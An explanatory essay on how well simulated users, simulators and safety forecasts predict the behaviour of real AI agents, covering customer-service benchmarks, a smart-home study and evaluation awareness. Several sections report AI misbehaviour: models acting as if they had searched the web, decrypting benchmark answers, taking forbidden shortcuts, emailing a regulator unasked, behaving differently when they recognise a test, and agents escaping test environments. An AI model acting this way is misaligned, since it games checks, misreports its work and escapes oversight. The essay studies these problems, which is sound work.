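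The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The margin of error on the human figure is roughly four points, so the 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though 77.8% is the highest of many results. The agent's success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

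The transcripts suggest that simulated customers are easier to serve because they answer more fully and complain less. In one retail task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later wrote "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest politely that the agent try something else.

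To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues built an index of likeness to people that runs from 0 to 100. For each feature of the conversation, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

likeness = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's. Its likeness score on this feature is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Four of the index's six equally weighted parts are averages of such scores. The fifth compares how simulators and people rated the agent afterwards, and the sixth compares how often the agent succeeded with each.

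| Part of the index | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How they share information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Whole index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

People score 92.7 rather than 100 because groups of people differ from each other. About two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from writing style and ratings. The agent's success rate matters most to someone who only wants a score, and on that measure the best simulator was nearly as close to people as people were to each other. GPT-4o was also fairly close on success (90.4), although its writing was very unlike a person's (31.5 for style). A simulator can therefore seem unrealistic and still give roughly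 the right success rates, just as a paper test can predict daily functioning without resembling it.

More capable models did not always simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Telling a simulator to act more naturally did not reliably help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

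### Customers and the scoring program disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The program may still be right in these cases. A customer will probably be satisfied with a refund that breaks company policy, and may be dissatisfied when the agent correctly refuses one. People also see only the conversation, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record. But some of the answer keys were faulty, and the program rejects acceptable solutions that differ from the key. A company would want to know whether its customers are content as well as whether its records are correct. τ-bench measures only the records, and the disagreement shows that correct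 records are a poor guide to customer satisfaction.

Simulated customers do not fill this gap. After the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale's range, and gave it a better overall score. But it was slightly less likely than people to judge the task complete.

The human participants were playing a role and had no money or travel plans at stake, so real customers may be less patient. The researchers discarded conversations that an AI grader judged to be poor role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, the grader rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the grader tended to reject confused or careless customers, the remaining participants were easier to serve than the public, and the true gap is wider than 14 points.

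### Success with different simulators and different people

The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose this model, which dates from May 2024, because it came out before τ-bench and so could not have seen the tasks in training. Success rates from such an old model are weak evidence about current agents, but the study shows how much a score can depend on the customer.

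They first kept the agent fixed and changed the simulator, using all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of about nine points. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each figure is an average of only three runs, and scores varied by more than three points between runs.

The comparison with people used only 18 of the 115 tasks, so its success rates cannot be compared with those for the full set. To choose the 18, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by whether the agent had passed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the runs, and took three from each group. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the selected tasks.

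Seshadri and colleagues measure the mismatch with a calibration error, which is the average gap between success with people and success with simulated users, ignoring its direction:

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated users|

The sum runs over the difficulty levels, and the weight w is the share of the human conversations at each level. The gaps for American participants were widest at two levels:

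| Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 |

With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2, or 25.9 points. This measure ignores the direction of each error. The simulation was too pessimistic about the first group of tasks and too optimistic about the second, so the errors largely cancel in the plain averages, 30% and 34.9%, which differ by less than five points. Over all six levels, the calibration error for American participants was 15.1 points.

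Some of the error probably comes from how the tasks were chosen rather than from the simulated users. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time, so choosing tasks with five failures can include some that the agent was merely unlucky on. The agent would probably have scored above 0% on a fresh set of runs, even with the same simulator. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by selection, because 60% was already slightly below the agent's average on the retail tasks. That drop is better evidence of a real difference, although it is based on three tasks. Rerunning the simulator on the 18 chosen tasks and comparing people with those new results would have removed the bias.

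### Whom the simulator represents

The calibration error was larger for Black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English than for White Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the Black participants and 50.6% with the White participants, and the calibration errors were 20.3 and 11.7 points. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for the White participants.

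On the same 18 tasks, the simulated success rate was 50.0%. This was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on the simulation would not know that its agent was serving some customers worse.

For participants aged 18 to 34, the researchers could also compare countries:

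| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Success with people | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be chance, but the difference between dialect groups in the American sample was not. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Race and dialect coincided completely in the American sample, so the study cannot show that dialect itself caused the difference. The agent may have misinterpreted certain phrasings, or the groups may have differed in another way that the adjustments did not account for.

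Giving the simulator an identity had mixed effects. When the researchers gave it an Indian name and said it lived in Mumbai, the calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. Doing the same with Kenyan names and Nairobi raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might neglect how the agent should respond when a customer misunderstands a question or leaves out half of the request. A better agent could prevent some of the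 failures that start with a customer's mistake.

### Simulators that ignore their instructions

A newer agent's score also depends on the choice of simulator. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks for a shop, an airline, a phone company and a bank, and changed only the model that played the customer. Across seven simulators, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% on all tasks and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks alone. Each simulator did each task only once, so part of this variation is due to chance.

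Jain and Sandhu checked whether each simulator followed its own instructions, which include waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. They did not compare the simulators with people. The simulator broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Most often it revealed something too early. For example, one simulated phone customer opened by giving a name and number the agent had not yet requested.

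When customers volunteered information early, the agent's chance of success barely changed, but it made about one fewer tool call on average in successful conversations. It passed these tests without showing that it could find out what it needed. A more obvious fault occurred when a simulated customer claimed to have turned off a phone's airplane mode without doing so, and the agent still passed the task.

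A simulator that follows every instruction may still behave unlike a person, and language models wrote and applied most of the checks in this study. Checking whether simulators follow instructions is still a useful first step, because it needs no human participants and can rule out those that clearly don't.

Faulty tasks and unrealistic simulated customers can distort the same score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that such losses compound. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, the whole test preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a conceptual model, not a proven result, and nobody can yet quantify all three parts. Errors can also cancel out. Broken tasks lowered scores on Terminal-Bench and easy simulated customers raised them on τ-bench, so a test with both faults might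 report roughly the right success rate.

### A camera in a smart home

Agents that control devices raise the same question about the physical world, such as whether a real light would be off when a simulator reports that an agent has turned it off. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matching scenarios in a smart-home simulator and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lights. Before each session, they checked that the camera could tell on from off, and they discarded the session if daylight made this impossible.

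In the largest set of trials, software carried out fixed plans without an AI agent making decisions. The simulator passed all 240 light trials. In the real home, the camera caught 42 brief failures, in which a light was in the wrong state when the check took place. The researchers call the share of simulator passes that fail in reality the false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = real failures among simulator passes / simulator passes = 42 / 240 = 17.5%

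The failures happened when the system switched a light off and checked a fraction of a second later, while the light was still visibly on. All 240 trials passed once the lights had settled, so the simulator reproduced the final result correctly but not the moments before it.

Zhan and colleagues then let an AI agent choose the actions in 32 trials:

| Failures after the simulator had passed the trial | Fixed plans | AI agent |
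|---|---|---|
| State reported by the home's software | 20 of 240 | 4 of 32 |
| Light as the camera saw it | 42 of 240 | 12 of 32 |
| Light after it had settled | 0 of 240 | 0 of 32 |

The researchers timed the checks differently for the two columns, so the rates are not directly comparable, although the agent's look higher. Both columns show the same pattern of brief failures and correct final states.

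A lamp staying on for an extra quarter of a second is harmless unless an agent reads its state too soon and acts on it, but some delays are much longer. In the same home, the software reported the wrong state of a television for at least about 160 seconds after someone had switched it on by other means. Timing can also change an agent's score within a simulator. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which waiting three seconds before checking the lights raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%.

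Adding a second simulator did not help. The researchers replayed 160 of the light trials in another program, and the two simulators agreed on every trial that both could judge. Both passed trials in which the camera had recorded a light in the wrong state. Their agreement was not evidence that either was right, because neither modelled the delay.

These results come mainly from one home, and the size of the problem depends on the devices. At an office and a second home, 200 more trials produced no failures in the reported or settled state. The relays there report a change only after the device confirms it. The cameras at those sites were too slow to detect failures shorter than a second.

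The failures were also fairly predictable. Zhan and colleagues used earlier trials to estimate the risk of failure for each kind of check and device path, then fixed the estimates before testing them on a new path from a door sensor to a lamp. Their forecasts beat a simpler method in all 11 sessions, but a plain table of each device's usual delay did better still in seven of the last eight. A developer might get most of the benefit by measuring the delays once and telling the agent to wait.

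### What simulation does well

Simulated users cost very little. In Jain and Sandhu's study, one that followed its instructions fairly well cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, or less than seven dollars for all 375 tasks, not counting the cost of the agent. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, people would need about 60 hours to go through 375 tasks once, and a developer may want to repeat the test after every change to the agent.

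Agents are inconsistent, so they need to be tested on the same task repeatedly. To estimate whether an agent can pass a task eight times in a row, a developer has to run it at least eight times, resetting the database each time. When real people play the user, each run also needs a new participant who doesn't already know how the conversation goes, and who will phrase the request differently.

Mistakes in a simulation are also harmless. An agent can cancel the wrong flight or refund the wrong card without anyone losing a holiday or money. Zhan and colleagues tested lights because the same failures would have been unsafe to rehearse on a cooker. As with drivers and pedestrians, simulation is most useful and hardest to check in the most dangerous cases. Checking is harder still if an agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

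Designers can also make the simulation harder in controlled ways. For voice agents, Sierra adds accents, street noise, bad connections and customers who interrupt. The best voice agents from three companies completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear sound and 26% to 38% under these conditions. Every agent faced the same difficulties, which would be impossible to arrange with real callers. But Sierra compared one simulation with another, so these figures don't show how the agents would do on real calls.

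The strongest argument for simulation is that it allows a broad comparison of agents. If an easy simulator adds ten points to every agent's score, the best agent still comes first. This may often be true, but neither study with human customers can confirm it, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues tested a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers. A simulator could rank agents in the wrong order if they respond differently to its customers. For example, an agent that asks few questions might do well with simulated customers who volunteer everything and badly with people who don't, while one that asks more does equally well with both.

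Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. If two agents succeed with 64% and 74% of people, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 330 human conversations per agent. Their study collected 495 conversations for one agent, so a company could run this check on two or three finalists but could hardly do so for every agent it considers.

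## Which lessons carry over from testing people to testing AI agents

Replacing simulated customers with people follows the same logic as the kitchen studies, but most other parallels between patients and agents are inferences. Caban applies standards from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, to agent tests but does not mention virtual tests of people. However, researchers studying agents have begun to gather direct evidence on some of the same problems.

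### Realism and prediction

A virtual shop can look real and still predict little about a patient's daily life. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a similar result in a simulation of ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations after the newer model's release.

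The simulated conversations looked very much like real ones to GPT-5.2, which labelled 5.12% of the simulated ones and 5.38% of the real ones as tests when asked to classify them. Yet for GPT-5.4, the same method underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation software and the real product, which may not be visible in a transcript.

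Forecasts were still more accurate when the replayed conversations resembled current use. Forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which are less like current use, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Rankings and rates

Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and real rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. The researchers calculated the correlation on a logarithmic scale, so doubling every forecast would not change it, just as adding five errors to every score didn't change the correlation in the invented virtual shop. Pooling very rare misbehaviours with much more common ones also raises the forecast correlation.

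The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, those in which a misbehaviour became at least one and a half times as common or as rare. A set of prompts chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before correctly predicted seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. A developer could use these forecasts to decide what to investigate before a release, but not to promise that a fault will stay below a given rate.

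This supports relative validity for successive models from one company. It doesn't show that a mock customer-service desk would rank competing companies' agents correctly.

### The software around the model

The virtual kitchen came with a short gesture drill because some people struggle with touchscreens. Agents can have similar trouble with their harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Zhan and colleagues ran the same model in three harnesses in their smart-home simulator. In one harness, every run followed the intended scenario closely enough to be compared with the real home. In the other two, only 52% to 88% of runs did. One of those two also reached 100% when the researchers changed the model and the service that ran it, so the problem came from the combination of harness, model and service.

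A developer could adapt the gesture drill by giving an agent a few tasks that need the tools but almost no judgement, such as opening a record, changing one field and saving it. This idea extrapolates from the kitchen studies, and Zhan and colleagues did not test it. Even rare faults could affect many runs. If 2% of tool calls fail and a task needs 20 calls, about a third of runs will include at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), although a good agent may recover from some of them.

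Subtracting these failures from the score makes sense when the test uses different tools from those in real use. If customers will use the agent with the same harness, the harness's faults are part of the product and should count in the score, much as clumsiness is part of some patients' difficulty with real kitchens.

### Choosing a criterion for agents

The people who played customers on τ-bench had nothing at stake, so their conversations were a staged task, like the Real Kitchen. Agreement with them is useful evidence but not the final criterion.

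Two OpenAI studies drew on real use instead. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with conversations after release. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas one might expect agents to behave better when tested, so the direction of the error also has to be measured.

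Williams and colleagues had the same AI grader label misbehaviour in the simulated and real conversations, so the two measurements aren't fully independent. If the grader misses a subtle deception in both, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. The same objection applies to validating virtual tests against paper tests, since two measures can agree because they share a fault.

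### What repetition can fix

Testing thousands of exact copies of an agent largely removes the random variation that made driving simulators unreliable for individual patients. If an agent succeeds in 70% of independent runs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points after 100 runs and less than one point after 10,000.

Repeating a biased test doesn't correct the bias. If simulated customers are more helpful than real ones, 10,000 conversations will give a very precise estimate of how the agent does with overly helpful customers. Running the same 50 tasks again also doesn't show how the agent would do on a different 50.

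### Agents that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, but they used different transcripts, so the two studies don't show a trend.

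The measurement is also biased by which model wrote the replies in a real conversation. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models being tested. Asking a model directly shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it notices one unprompted. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified 99.99% of runs from one group of safety tests as tests, but had mentioned being tested in its own reasoning in only 26.8% of them.

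A model may still recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's checks of internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of safety-audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

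The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure made a large difference, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was wrong.
- In a small experiment that the author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed (57% to 53%).
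- Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on their answers.

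Some of these results may be compatible. The line that peralice added both announced a test and hinted at what it measured. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, information about what the test measured was the kind that mattered.

People also know when they are being tested, and a driver may take more care with an instructor in the car. But clinicians mostly use virtual tests to find out what a patient can do, and a patient with a poor memory can't remember a shopping list by realising that it is a test. Safety tests of agents are meant to show what an agent will do when it could do otherwise, so their results are more at risk if the agent recognises the test.

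Tests of ability can also give misleading results when an agent recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers instead of finding them by ordinary research.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers often test a model's safety with an AI auditor that plays the user and makes up the results of the model's actions. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make these audits more convincing. At each step, the auditor drafted four actions, revised each one twice using criticism from a copy of the model being tested, and continued with the version the copy rated most realistic.

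The researchers then showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

| Model tested | Ordinary audit judged more realistic | Revised audit judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
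| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Every model improved, but none came close to 50%. Running the model inside a real coding harness also helped Sonnet 4.6 (9% to 21%) and GPT-5.5 (0.1% to 3%) on coding tasks. The gains for three other models were too small to be statistically reliable.

Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, after finding evidence of wrongdoing and failing to reach a person. The realistic versions left out this combination of events, and GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell. As in the older dispute over control and realism, a designer who makes the scene more ordinary may remove the situation the test was meant to examine.

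AI models may always be able to recognise some tests as tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if the test environment were realistic.

### Training and rapid replacement

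Rerunning an agent causes no practice effects, but its training may have included similar tasks, or even the answers. Anthropic notes that answers to the web research test have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and other public pages. A high score may then reflect familiarity instead of the ability to handle something new, which tests of executive functions try to measure in people.

Training in a mock environment can also teach agents the wrong habits. Zhou and colleagues warn that developers who optimise agents for unrealistic simulated users may make them less suited to what real users need. For example, an agent trained on simulated customers who volunteer everything might never learn to ask questions.

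Training can even make a model behave differently in tests than in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code in tests but not in real use. This shows that such a split is possible, but not that it is common. The same paper cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention a test.

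Validation results also go out of date much faster for agents. Lew and colleagues waited ten months to see how 11 patients drove. The four model releases that Williams and colleagues studied all fell within a shorter period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 misbehaviours they tracked in GPT-5.4, 11 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model. The other nine were more stable, so some old results still hold, but a developer can't know in advance which ones.

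### Caban's psychometric standards

Caban proposes holding agent tests to standards that psychologists use for tests of people. Of the 55 papers on AI evaluation that Caban examined, 26 included no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters, such as kappa. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so the share without such a measure may be lower in the field as a whole.

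The most useful of the eight recommendations is to compare simulated users with real ones before relying on the simulated ones. Caban suggests using at least 50 matched tasks and testing different groups of users separately, which could reveal a dialect gap like the one Seshadri and colleagues found. Other recommendations are to have experts check whether tasks test the right ability, to use AI judges from at least two companies and to publish reliability figures with every score.

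For simulated users, Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70, measured by an intraclass correlation like the one used for the virtual kitchen's retest, but acknowledges that the threshold is a round number chosen by convention. Fifty tasks would be too few to measure agreement precisely, because the 95% confidence interval around an observed 0.70 would run from about 0.53 to 0.82.

The multiplicative model is harder to defend. Caban defines task validity as how closely the mix of tasks matches an ideal mix, simulated-user validity as how well results with simulated users agree with results from real people, and scoring validity as how well the scoring agrees with an independent standard. The product of the three is supposed to be an upper limit on the validity of the whole test. In Caban's example, it is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

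This assumes that the three kinds of fault are independent. Suppose the figures are shares of test cases, so that faulty tasks spoil 30% of cases, unrealistic users 20% and bad scoring 25%. If the faults are independent, 42% of cases remain sound. If they overlap as much as possible, 70% remain sound, and if they never overlap, only 25% do. The product is therefore not an upper limit unless the faults are independent.

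Faults probably coincide. A vague instruction can confuse the simulated customer and also lead the test's author to write the wrong answer key. A single company's models may write the tasks, play the customers and judge the results. Caban discusses this reliance on one company's models only as a reason the true validity may be below the product, and still treats the product as an upper limit.

The three quantities are also different kinds of measure, so it isn't clear what their product means. Standard test theory has a similar-looking rule, in which unreliable scores lower a correlation by a known factor. Psychologists can derive that rule from stated assumptions, but Caban offers no such derivation for the product.

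Caban could not fill in the scoring figure for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations. Three of the four benchmarks score answers with a fixed program, which gives the same answer the same score every time, even when that score is wrong. For example, a program that looks only for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital of France." Caban's validity figure of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the benchmark's airline tasks.

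Caban suggests that companies should not base important decisions on a test whose three parts multiply to 0.50 or less without independent checks, and should redesign a test at 0.30 or less. In the example above, the same test could fall below both limits or above both, depending only on the amount of overlap. The three parts are worth reporting separately, because a problem with each needs a different repair, but their product is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release an agent.

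### Better simulation or evidence from real use?

Simulation is the better choice when a mistake would do serious damage and a developer needs an answer before release. It still carries some risk. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left test environments and reached real systems, as Reuters reported that December. Anthropic cited disclosures about cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

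Making a simulation more realistic can make forecasts more accurate. Williams and colleagues estimate that if their software had matched the real product exactly, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also simulated coding agents, which is harder because the agents change files and use networks. Another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model that compared real and simulated endings picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

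Evidence from real use covers situations that test designers did not think to include, and it records the outcomes that tests are supposed to predict. But it arrives only after customers have encountered the faults. It also covers only agents that a company chose to release, much as relatives could rate only the patients who were still driving. Real conditions also change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because the company changed the model's instructions after release.

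Detecting rare faults takes a lot of evidence from either source. A developer needs about 90,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs once in 30,000. A company with its own records can replay that many, but outsiders have to rely on public conversations. In the study by Williams and colleagues, predictions from public conversations about which of two models would misbehave less were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

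A developer can combine the two by recording its forecasts before each release and checking them against real use afterwards. Most forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and a developer could attach that margin to forecasts for its next model. The margin would be much less reliable if the new model had new tools or different users.
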